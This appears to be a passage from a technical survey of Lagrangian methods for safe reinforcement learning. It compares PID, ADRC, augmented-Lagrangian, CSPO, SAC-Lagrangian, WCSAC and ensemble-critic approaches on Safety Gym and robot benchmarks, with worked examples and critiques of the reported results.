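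TRPO-Lagrangian's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is weak evidence that it is the better algorithm. The lead came mostly from the Point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian had 0.348. On the Car robot, their returns were nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.373.

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both failed on the Doggo robot. They kept violations near 0.02, but PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. Plain PPO and TRPO learned to walk with the same robot and earned high returns. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion, but they did not identify the cause.

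Tessler and colleagues describe a mechanism that could explain this. If the penalty is large early in training, the agent may focus only on the constraint and settle into a poor policy before it learns how to earn reward. A robot that never learns to walk has little chance to run into anything, so Doggo's low violation scores are weak evidence about the safety of a robot that can walk. They also make the Lagrangian averages over all 18 environments look somewhat better than they should.

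Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has a weakness too. A run whose cost swings far above and below the limit can have the same average as a steady one, so the metric does not capture the oscillations to which Lagrangian methods are prone. Ray and colleagues also note that any algorithm of this type is limited in how far it can reduce harm during training, because an agent without a store of past experience has to keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning from them.

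OpenAI released the code for all five algorithms with the benchmark. Many details of the 2019 set-up remain in later libraries. SafePO, for example, still uses a default limit of 25 and trains for 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo.

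## PID-Lagrangian and later multiplier updates

The multiplier $\lambda$ in PPO-Lagrangian adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. As a result, it lags behind the cost and training tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applies the standard engineering remedy, setting $\lambda$ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller.

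### The PID rule

After each batch, the algorithm computes the excess, its running total and the latest rise in cost:

$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\ J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}).$$

It then sets the multiplier from all three:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

The designer chooses the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the ordinary update with learning rate $K_I$.

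The proportional term responds to the current excess and is zero when the excess is zero, so it cannot enforce the limit alone. In the two-speed example, the policy stops changing only when $\lambda = 0.6$, and with $K_P = 1$ and no other term, that happens at $p = 0.8$, four times the limit. The integral term removes this lasting violation because it can hold $\lambda$ at 0.6 while the excess is zero. The derivative term raises $\lambda$ whenever the cost is climbing, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation occurs. It never lowers $\lambda$ when the cost falls, because of the maximum with zero.

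Suppose the limit is 25, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the running total stands at 100. The cost rises from 40 to 50. The total becomes 125, and $\lambda = 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.1 = 3.85$. If the cost then drops to 20, the total falls to 120 and $\lambda = -0.5 + 1.2 + 0 = 0.7$. With the integral term alone, the multiplier would have gone from 1.25 to 1.20.

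Reacting this quickly also amplifies noise, because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the cost. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages, and measure the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

### Why the proportional term damps the oscillation

The argument treats training as continuous motion. Let $x$ be the policy's weights, $f = -J_r$ and $g = J_c - d$. A Lagrangian method moves $x$ with velocity $\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda\nabla g$ and changes the multiplier at the rate $\dot\lambda = \alpha g$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

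$$\ddot x + A\,\dot x + \alpha\,g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\nabla^2 g.$$

This equation has the same form as that of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and $A\dot x$ acts as friction. John Platt and Alan Barr derived the equation in the 1980s and showed that the motion settles on a solution if $A$ is positive definite.

In the two-speed example, return and cost are both linear in $p$. Their second derivatives are zero, so $A = 0$ and nothing slows the circling.

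A proportional term adds $K_P\,g$ to $\lambda$, so it adds $K_P\,\nabla g^\top\dot x$ to the rate of change of $\lambda$. The friction becomes $A + K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can increase the friction but never reduce it. The derivative term's effect is less clear. It weakens both the friction and the pull, and adds a drag that depends on the constraint's curvature. Stooke and colleagues warn that this drag may cause instability. They left a rigorous analysis of the new terms, including how to choose the gains, for later work.

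The table shows the two-speed run repeated with a policy rate of 0.1 and $K_I = 0.1$, first with the integral term alone and then with $K_P = 1$ added.

| Update | $p$, integral only | $\lambda$, integral only | $p$, with $K_P = 1$ | $\lambda$, with $K_P = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
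| 63 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 78 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 94 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With the proportional term, $p$ peaks at 0.61 instead of 0.88, dips only to 0.14 and then settles at the best feasible policy. It gets below the limit slightly later (at update 30 instead of 27), but the total excess cost up to that point is 7.1 instead of 12.8. The swings halve about every 13 updates at a gain of $K_P = 1$, but would take about 14,000 updates to halve at a gain a thousand times smaller.

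### Making the multiplier independent of units

If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but the right price on cost becomes ten times higher, and all the gains have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient. With $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the policy follows

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}.$$

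At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost now influence the update equally, whatever their units. In the two-speed example, $\beta = 0.6$ and the balancing multiplier is 1 instead of 0.6. It would still be 1 if the rewards were in cents instead of dollars.

On PointGoal1, the Safety Gym task in which the simplest robot drives to goals among hazards, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the rescaling, the three runs learned very differently, but with it their curves for cost, return and $\lambda$ were nearly the same. The gains still depend on the units of cost, because the controller's input $\Delta$ is a cost.

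### The Safety Gym results

Stooke and colleagues built the controller into PPO and tested it on four tasks that covered all three Safety Gym robots. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, set $K_P$ to 0, 0.25 or 1, and ran each setting four times. They measured safety by summing the excess cost over all of training, which counts oscillations that an average would hide.

With the integral term alone, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. A larger $K_I$ reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but it also lowered the return. On the task where Doggo presses buttons, the return fell because, at $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, so for much of the time the policy was hardly learning from reward. Adding a proportional term and using $K_I = 0.001$ controlled the cost about as well,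 while keeping the multiplier fairly steady and the return high. On all four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost for every $K_I$ below about 0.1.

The researchers tested the derivative term on a smaller scale. It removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. On two other tasks, where they raised the cost limit in mid-training, the term made the cost rise to the new limit more gradually.

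This is good evidence that a proportional term helps, since the compared runs differed only in the gains. The claim of a new state of the art over the 2019 Safety Gym results is harder to assess, because the policy network had a memory component and the Doggo limits were 50 to 200 instead of 25. Doggo earned almost no reward under Lagrangian methods in 2019 but earned some here even with the ordinary multiplier update, so the controller cannot explain that improvement.

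### Return-cost frontiers

Most comparisons of multiplier updates use one cost limit per task and don't show how much return was possible at that limit. Spoor and colleagues measured this on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four of them, the Point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. In the other four, a simulated Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant has to run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

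For each of the eight tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and plotted the final return against the final cost. The upper edge of these points is an estimate of the return-cost frontier, the best return available at each level of cost. They then trained three more versions at each of two cost limits, one with the fixed multiplier chosen from the frontier for that limit, one with the ordinary gradient-ascent update, and one with a PID update. With ten seeds per configuration, this came to $8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ runs of 35 million steps each.

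The slope of the frontier is the extra return the agent could get for each additional unit of allowed cost (0.6 in the two-speed example). On the circling task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, so a limit of 10 reduces return a lot, while raising the limit from 50 to 100 adds little. On the button task, the slope is roughly constant.

Hopper's frontier is steep at limits below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Paternain and colleagues' duality proof shows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit, so its slope cannot increase as the limit rises. The trained networks therefore probably fell well short of the best possible return somewhere in the middle range, although smoothing of the curve may also contribute to its shape.

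All runs used the gradient rescaling that is meant to bring the right multiplier close to 1, but the best fixed value still ranged from 0.07, for Hopper at a limit of 400, to 7.95, for the button task at a limit of 10. On the goal-reaching task alone, it was 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. The rescaling removes the effect of units, but how strongly safety and reward conflict still depends on the task and the limit.

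### No update rule wins throughout

The table gives the mean return and cost over the last 5% of training for five of the sixteen combinations of task and limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed $\lambda$: return / cost | Gradient ascent: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointPush1, 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | 0.59 / 8.88 | 1.98 / 10.68 |
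| PointPush1, 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 5.49 / 20.36 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 / 2.96 | 3,128 / 22.64 | 3,132 / 29.82 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

Gradient ascent has the highest return among the methods whose mean cost is within the limit in seven of the sixteen cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three exceed the limit. The best method can also change with the limit on the same task. On the box-pushing task, only PID stays within a limit of 25, and only gradient ascent stays within a limit of 10.

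PID exceeded the limit in seven cases. Gradient ascent exceeded it in four, never by more than 11%. PID's worst case was PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, where it ended at 27.47. Its return of 22.34 there looks excellent only because the agent violated the constraint.

Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ with no derivative term, and acknowledge this as a limitation, so their result may not hold for other gains. The gradient-ascent rule had a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times $K_I$. PointGoal1 ended with an excess of 17.5. At that excess, the integral term grows by 0.00175 per update, or about 3 over all 1,750 updates of the run, while the best fixed multiplier for that task and limit was 4.67. The proportional term added less than 0.002 to $\lambda$. Stooke and colleagues had used values of $K_P$ between 0.1 and 1. The experiment therefore mostly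 compared a fast integral controller with a slow one. It also shows that a method called PID in a library may have almost none of the damping for which Stooke and colleagues proposed it.

The fixed multiplier was unreliable in practice, although Spoor and colleagues chose it using the whole frontier, which should have made it hard to beat. On the circling task with a limit of 25, it produced a cost of 4.75. They attribute such misses to smoothing. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier had a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697. A method whose average cost meets the limit can therefore still produce individual runs that exceed it, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

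Their main advice is to test every method at several limits, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flat. For example, they suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. This seems right, and it weakens much of the earlier evidence, including the 2019 comparison, which used a limit of 25 throughout.

### ADRC: a moving target and an estimated disturbance

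PID control has three gains to tune. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that its performance depends too much on these gains. They instead use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which changes the PID rule in two ways.

First, the controller follows a reference $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit $d$. If training starts at a steady cost of 100 with a limit of 25, and the speed setting is $c_r = 0.1$, the reference is still about 80 after 10 time units and 28 after 50. This avoids the huge early excess over the target that would otherwise drive $\lambda$ far too high.

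Second, an observer estimates everything that moves the cost apart from $\lambda$, such as noise and the policy's own learning, and the controller cancels the estimate. After substitution, the rule is

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)(J_c - r) + (k_d + \omega)(\dot J_c - \dot r) + \omega k_p\!\int (J_c - r)\,dt - \ddot r,$$

which is a PID rule with a moving target and linked gains. The observer's speed $\omega$ must exceed a lower bound, which the algorithm estimates during training from changes in the measured cost.

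Zhang and colleagues present PID control as a special case of their method, which is true only if some gains may be negative. Their PID baseline has a proportional gain of 0.1 and integral and derivative gains of 0.01. Matching the derivative gain requires $k_d + \omega = 0.01$, so if both terms are positive, $\omega$ is below 0.01. Matching the proportional gain puts $k_p$ below 0.1. The integral gain $\omega k_p$ is then below 0.001, but the baseline's is 0.01. Their stability theory requires positive gains, so it does not cover the baseline.

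The headline claim is that ADRC cuts the rate of violations by up to 74%. With PPO, averaged over five seeds, the share of training episodes above the limit was:

| Task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

These are large improvements. Removing either the moving target or the adaptive $\omega$ made the results on RacecarGoal clearly worse, so both parts seem to contribute. But some of the safety comes from staying well below the cost limit. On Hopper with TRPO, ADRC cut violations from 39% to 1%, but the average cost fell to 12 under a limit of 25 and the return dropped from 1,448 to 1,081. On Swimmer with TRPO, both return and safety improved.

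ADRC still needs tuning, despite the claim that it doesn't. On CarPush with PPO, it had violations in 16% of episodes at $k_p = 0.1$ but 86% at $k_p = 1$, and the latter is worse than both PID (67%) and the ordinary update (46%). The PID baseline used the library's default gains on every task, so we can't tell from this comparison how a tuned PID controller would have performed.

The reported results also contain errors. For TRPO and two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3, the numbers for CarPush in one table reappear in another as CarGoal, and for DDPG and TD3 the rows for PID and the ordinary update are swapped. The PPO results above do not have this problem, but the paper's evidence that ADRC works equally well with other base algorithms needs to be corrected before anyone relies on it.

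### Augmented Lagrangians

Damping can also come from the objective. An augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. The gradient of this penalty grows with the violation, so it acts like an addition to the multiplier that responds immediately. Without a multiplier, the quadratic penalty would have to be infinitely strong to enforce the limit. In the two-speed example, maximising $0.6p - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(p - 0.2)^2$ gives $p = 0.2 + 0.6/\beta$, which exceeds the limit for every finite $\beta$. A multiplier still applies when the violation is zero, so adding one makes a moderate $\beta$ sufficient.

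Augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO), from 2023, applied this idea to PPO. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives the standard form of the method, in which the effective multiplier on cost is $\max(0,\ \lambda + \rho g)$, where $\rho$ is the penalty strength. The penalty therefore starts to act before the cost reaches the limit, at $g = -\lambda/\rho$. In the two-speed example, a proportional term with $K_P = \rho$ would give the same effective multiplier. With $\lambda = 0.6$, this multiplier equals 0.6 only at $p = 0.2$, so the best feasible policy is the only optimum, which no fixed multiplier can achieve.

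A quadratic penalty and a proportional term in the multiplier differ when the constraint is curved. Stooke and colleagues point out that the quadratic penalty also adds a term in $g\,\nabla^2 g$ to the friction, and this term can be negative. The proportional term doesn't add it.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use a simpler penalty that acts only during violations:

$$J_r - \lambda g - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\max(0, g)^2.$$

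They also add a "momentum" term to the multiplier update, proportional to the latest change in cost. These changes add up over successive updates to a term proportional to the cost itself, so the momentum term is equivalent to Stooke and colleagues' proportional term.

"Exact" in the method's full name refers to a theorem. According to it, any feasible policy at which the objective's gradient vanishes satisfies the original problem's optimality conditions if $\beta$ is above some finite value and $\lambda$ is close to its optimal value. The two-speed example contradicts this. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the objective is flat for all $p \le 0.2$, so $p = 0.1$ meets the theorem's conditions, but its return is 0.46, below the best feasible return of 0.52. The proof treats the one-sided penalty as the standard augmented Lagrangian, and the two differ below the limit. The algorithm can still leave such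 a point, because $\lambda$ falls while there is slack and $p$ then rises.

Ding and colleagues' second theorem concerns last-iterate convergence, that is, whether the final policy is good. They prove that the policy and multiplier of their augmented method almost surely approach a set in which the limiting motion can remain forever, up to an error from PPO's clipping. An endless cycle would also be such a set, so they exclude cycles by assuming that every set of this kind contains only feasible points that satisfy the optimality conditions. This assumption is reasonable in the two-speed example, because the penalty damps the oscillation whenever $p$ exceeds 0.2. For neural networks, it rules out in advance the cycling that the method is meant to prevent.

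Ding and colleagues tested the method on balancing tasks, a seven-jointed arm and a walking robot. They then tested it on a physical robot assembling gears, with no further training after simulation. They report higher task success and lower peak contact forces in gear assembly. Hardware tests are rare in this literature, so the result is valuable despite the gaps in the theory.

### CSPO: scaling the correction by steepness

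Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, adjusts for how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy, which a fixed penalty strength does not. A large correction overshoots when the cost responds strongly, and a small one achieves little when the cost hardly responds.

They start with the shortest change in the weights that would remove the violation if the constraint were a straight line. Its length is $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. Since the gradient is noisy, they aim to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation, and they turn this step into a penalty so that ordinary PPO updates can follow it. The resulting price on cost is

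$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,w\,\max(0, g), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a violation of 10 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the extra price is 0.12 if the gradient's length is 5, and 12 if it is 0.5. Because such swings could destabilise training, the algorithm clips $w$ and smooths it over updates. The penalty vanishes for every feasible policy, so it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

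In the two-speed example the gradient of the cost with respect to $p$ is 1, so $w$ is about 1 and CSPO reduces to a proportional term with $K_P = \alpha$ that switches off below the limit. The family resemblance is plain when the prices are side by side:

| Method | Price on cost in the policy update | When the added part acts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | $\lambda$ | never |
| PID with $K_D = 0$ | $\max(0,\ K_I I + K_P\,g)$ | above and below the limit |
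| APPO (standard form) | $\max(0,\ \lambda + \rho g)$ | from $g = -\lambda/\rho$ upwards |
| PPO-EAL, without momentum | $\lambda + \beta\max(0, g)$ | above the limit |
| CSPO | $\lambda + \alpha w\max(0, g)$ | above the limit |

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 25, with five seeds and 10 million steps. They also measured the time to safety, the average number of epochs (policy updates on 20,000 steps of data) that a method needs to get back below the limit after crossing it. Four of the nine tasks give a fair picture:

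| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, which strongly supports an immediate correction. However, it did not always have fewer violations. On PointButton, CSPO averaged 104 and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 83.

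The evidence for the steepness scaling is weaker. APPO, which has no such scaling, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's advantage elsewhere to the scaling, but the two methods also differ in how strong the penalty is and when it begins to act. Running CSPO with $w = 1$ and the same $\alpha$ would better isolate the effect of the scaling. Belouadah and colleagues also set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, while APPO's penalty strength was the same for every task. An automatic rule for $\alpha$ controlled the cost about as well as these hand-picked values but didn't consistently improve the return.

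Among methods that met the limit, CSPO had the highest return on all four navigation tasks, often by a small margin. On PointGoal, for example, its return was 23.8 and APPO's was 23.1. On HalfCheetah, CSPO's return was 2,008, well below PID's 2,798.

In this comparison, PID was among the best methods on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on PointGoal was 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, PID from the same library had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8 on that task at the same nominal limit. The runs differed in length, network size and controller settings, so a ranking that includes PID depends heavily on its configuration.

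## SAC-Lagrangian and learning from stored experience

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost limit to SAC. Because it reuses stored experience, a robot should need fewer collisions to learn to avoid them than with PPO-Lagrangian. The drawback is that SAC-Lagrangian relies heavily on a network's prediction of cost, whereas PPO-Lagrangian can set its multiplier from the costs the current policy has just incurred.

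### Two multipliers

SAC-Lagrangian records the cost of each step along with the reward. It trains a cost critic $Q_c$ towards the target $c + \gamma\,\bar Q_c(s',a')$, where the current policy supplies the next action $a'$. In the version that Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe, the actor then minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

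over states from the buffer, where $Q_r$ is the smaller of SAC's two reward critics. The multiplier follows the predicted cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb E[Q_c(s,a) - d]\big).$$

Because $Q_c$ predicts discounted cost, the designer has to convert the cost limit to a discounted one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 25 becomes about 2.5. The average of $Q_c$ also covers states from anywhere in an episode, whereas $J_c$ is the expected cost from the start. Some implementations avoid both problems by updating $\lambda$ with the measured cost of recent episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian does, but a few episodes give only a noisy estimate.

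SAC's automatically tuned temperature $\alpha$ is already a Lagrange multiplier for a minimum-entropy constraint, so SAC-Lagrangian has two multipliers, $\alpha$ and the one for the safety constraint. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that for a fixed $\alpha$, the Lagrangian of the entropy-constrained problem is SAC's usual objective minus a constant.

The two multipliers interact. In the two-speed example with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, the best policy for a given price is

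$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.6)/\alpha}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.6$, the correct multiplier without an entropy bonus, this gives $p = 0.5$, two and a half times the limit. Reducing $p$ to the limit of 0.2 requires $\lambda = 0.6 + 0.1\ln 4 \approx 0.74$. The multiplier must be 0.14 higher because the bonus rewards randomness, and here a more random policy chooses "fast" more often. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the required multiplier is 0.88.

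The entropy bonus also makes training steadier. Without it, the best policy jumps from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$ as $\lambda$ passes 0.6, but with it $p$ changes smoothly, and the only best policy at $\lambda = 0.74$ is $p = 0.2$. In the spring equation from the analysis of PID control, the bonus adds friction of $\alpha/(p(1-p))$, or 0.625 at the solution. With the same learning rates of 0.1, the oscillations shrink by half about every 21 updates, whereas they never die out without the bonus.

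Automatic tuning of $\alpha$ can remove this benefit. The policy $p = 0.2$ has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the required minimum entropy is lower, $\alpha$ falls to zero, the correct cost multiplier returns to 0.6 and the friction disappears. If the minimum is 0.6, the entropy constraint requires $p$ to be at least 0.29, while the cost limit requires it to be at most 0.2. No policy satisfies both constraints, so both multipliers grow without bound. Yang and colleagues advise setting a low minimum entropy in safety-critical tasks, or none at all.

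### An early test on a physical robot

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, developed SAC-Lagrangian to train Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg. Falls can damage its motors, and standing up again takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode. They therefore limited how far the body tilts, using the safety signal

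$$f = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big),$$

which is positive while the robot is reasonably upright. A critic predicts future values of $f$ for the actor. The multiplier, however, follows the recorded values of $f$ in the buffer, so the critic's errors don't affect it directly.

The constraint is lenient because it applies to the average of $f$. A robot that is perfectly upright on nine steps and pitched forward by 90° on the tenth has an average margin of $(9\times 15 - 75)/10 = 6$ degrees, which satisfies the constraint.

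On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half, using roughly 60,000 steps for each direction. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices, with 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces. An earlier experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues took 160,000 steps and hundreds of interventions to learn one gait.

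Most of this progress came from sources other than the safety constraint. A scheduler chose the walking direction that would bring the robot back towards the centre of its area, and a hand-designed controller stood it up after falls. Ha and colleagues attribute the faster learning to updating the networks at every step.

The constraint's own effect was measured only in simulation, where SAC-Lagrangian fell about 40 times before it had a successful policy and SAC without a safety term fell more than 100 times. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls than the learned multiplier, but finding that weight takes many training runs, and a physical robot would fall more in each one. This is a good argument for learning $\lambda$, though 40 falls is still a lot for an expensive machine.

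*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a later project, added a separate safe policy. The robot didn't fall while learning an energy-efficient gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait, and fell fewer than five times while learning to balance on two legs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a learned Lagrange multiplier is not the best way to prevent falls during training.

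### Why the cost critic tends to be too low

When $\lambda$ is updated using predicted cost, the cost critic affects both which actions the actor avoids and how strongly it avoids them. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost critic therefore needs to be more accurate than the reward critic. Reward estimates can be useful even when they are far off, as long as better actions get higher values. But the multiplier update compares predicted cost with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move $\lambda$ in the wrong direction.

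The errors also tend to be underestimates for the actions the actor chooses. Whenever $\lambda$ is positive, training pushes the actor towards actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. Suppose two actions both cost 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower estimate is 0.5 three times in four and 1.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75, even though neither estimate is biased on its own.

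The critic then learns from its own prediction for the next state, which spreads the error. If each step adds a downward error of 0.01, the total at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, or 40% of the discounted limit of 2.5. SAC uses the smaller of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimating reward. Doing the same for cost would make the underestimation worse.

Stored data add to the difficulty. Old records remain valid for training the critic, but the critic's predictions are reliable only for states and actions that the buffer covers well. The buffer may also consist mostly of data from much earlier policies. In four of the five locomotion tasks in *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), the buffer holds one million steps and training lasts one million steps, so the buffer never discards data from the untrained policy.

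Wu and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on two tasks by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted cost. SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) likewise attributes the poor safety of most off-policy Lagrangian methods to underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds the same problem in constrained methods generally, and adds a cost for returning to regions stored as dangerous in the agent's memory.

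The two-speed example shows how much depends on the signal that drives $\lambda$. Let the critic predict a cost of 0.7 for "fast" instead of 1, again with $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Signal that drives $\lambda$ | Final $p$ (also the true cost) | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost, correct critic | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Predicted cost, critic 30% too low | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Measured cost, critic 30% too low | 0.20 | 1.06 |

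With predicted cost, $\lambda$ stops rising when $0.7p = 0.2$, so the true cost ends up 43% above the limit. With measured cost, $\lambda$ keeps rising until it has compensated for the critic's error. This would not work if the critic predicted no cost at all for "fast", because raising $\lambda$ would not steer the actor away from it, and $\lambda$ would rise forever.

### WCSAC: a limit on the worst outcomes

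Even with a perfect critic, a policy that meets a limit on average cost can exceed that limit in many episodes. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes two steps. At each step it can move, which earns a reward and incurs a cost of 1, or stay still, which does neither. If the limit on average cost is 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step meets it with an expected cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes cost 2.

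Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), instead limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. It trains a second network to predict the variance $V_c$ of future cost. Assuming that future cost follows a bell curve, the CVaR is

$$\Gamma_q(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. $\Gamma_q$ replaces $Q_c$ in both the actor's loss and the multiplier update. At $q = 1$, the added term is zero and the method is SAC-Lagrangian. At $q = 0.1$, the factor before the square root is about 1.75. A predicted cost with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 would satisfy a limit of 25 on average, but $\Gamma_{0.1}$ is about 32.5, so $\lambda$ rises.

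A Gaussian fits rare accidents poorly. If an episode costs 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the worst tenth of episodes all cost 1, but the Gaussian formula estimates their average cost as only 0.63. Yang, Simão and colleagues later acknowledged in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the Gaussian version may underestimate cost. They found that learning the quantiles of the cost distribution makes the agent more cautious.

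WCSAC also misses part of the risk. Its critic predicts the cost that follows a chosen action, so $V_c$ leaves out the randomness of that choice. In the two-speed example, "fast" always has a cost of 1 and "slow" always has a cost of 0. Both variances are zero, so WCSAC settles on the same policy as SAC-Lagrangian, and one episode in five has a cost of five times the limit. In longer tasks, $V_c$ includes the randomness of later actions.

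More importantly for the bias problem, $V_c$ measures how much costs vary between episodes, not the critic's error. The extra margin can offset an underestimated mean, but nothing makes it larger where the critic's estimates are less reliable.

### Wu and colleagues' conservative ensemble

Wu and colleagues base the safety margin on the critic's own uncertainty. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. It then uses

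$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean} + k\cdot\text{standard deviation}$$

of their predictions as a cautious estimate, usually with $k = 0.5$. If four critics predict 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8, the mean of 2.4 is within a limit of 2.5, but the cautious estimate of 2.56 is above it.

A cautious estimate shrinks the set of policies that the algorithm treats as safe, which can reduce the return. CAL therefore applies the augmented-Lagrangian penalty that APPO uses to the cautious estimate. With the usual penalty strength of $\beta = 10$, an excess of 0.06 immediately raises the weight on cost by 0.6. Wu and colleagues argue that the two parts reinforce each other. In their account, the penalty damps oscillations, so the policy stays in one region and collects more data there. The critics' estimates then differ less, the margin shrinks, and the policy can use more of its cost allowance. In their experiments,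 the standard deviation of the critics' estimates fell towards zero during training.

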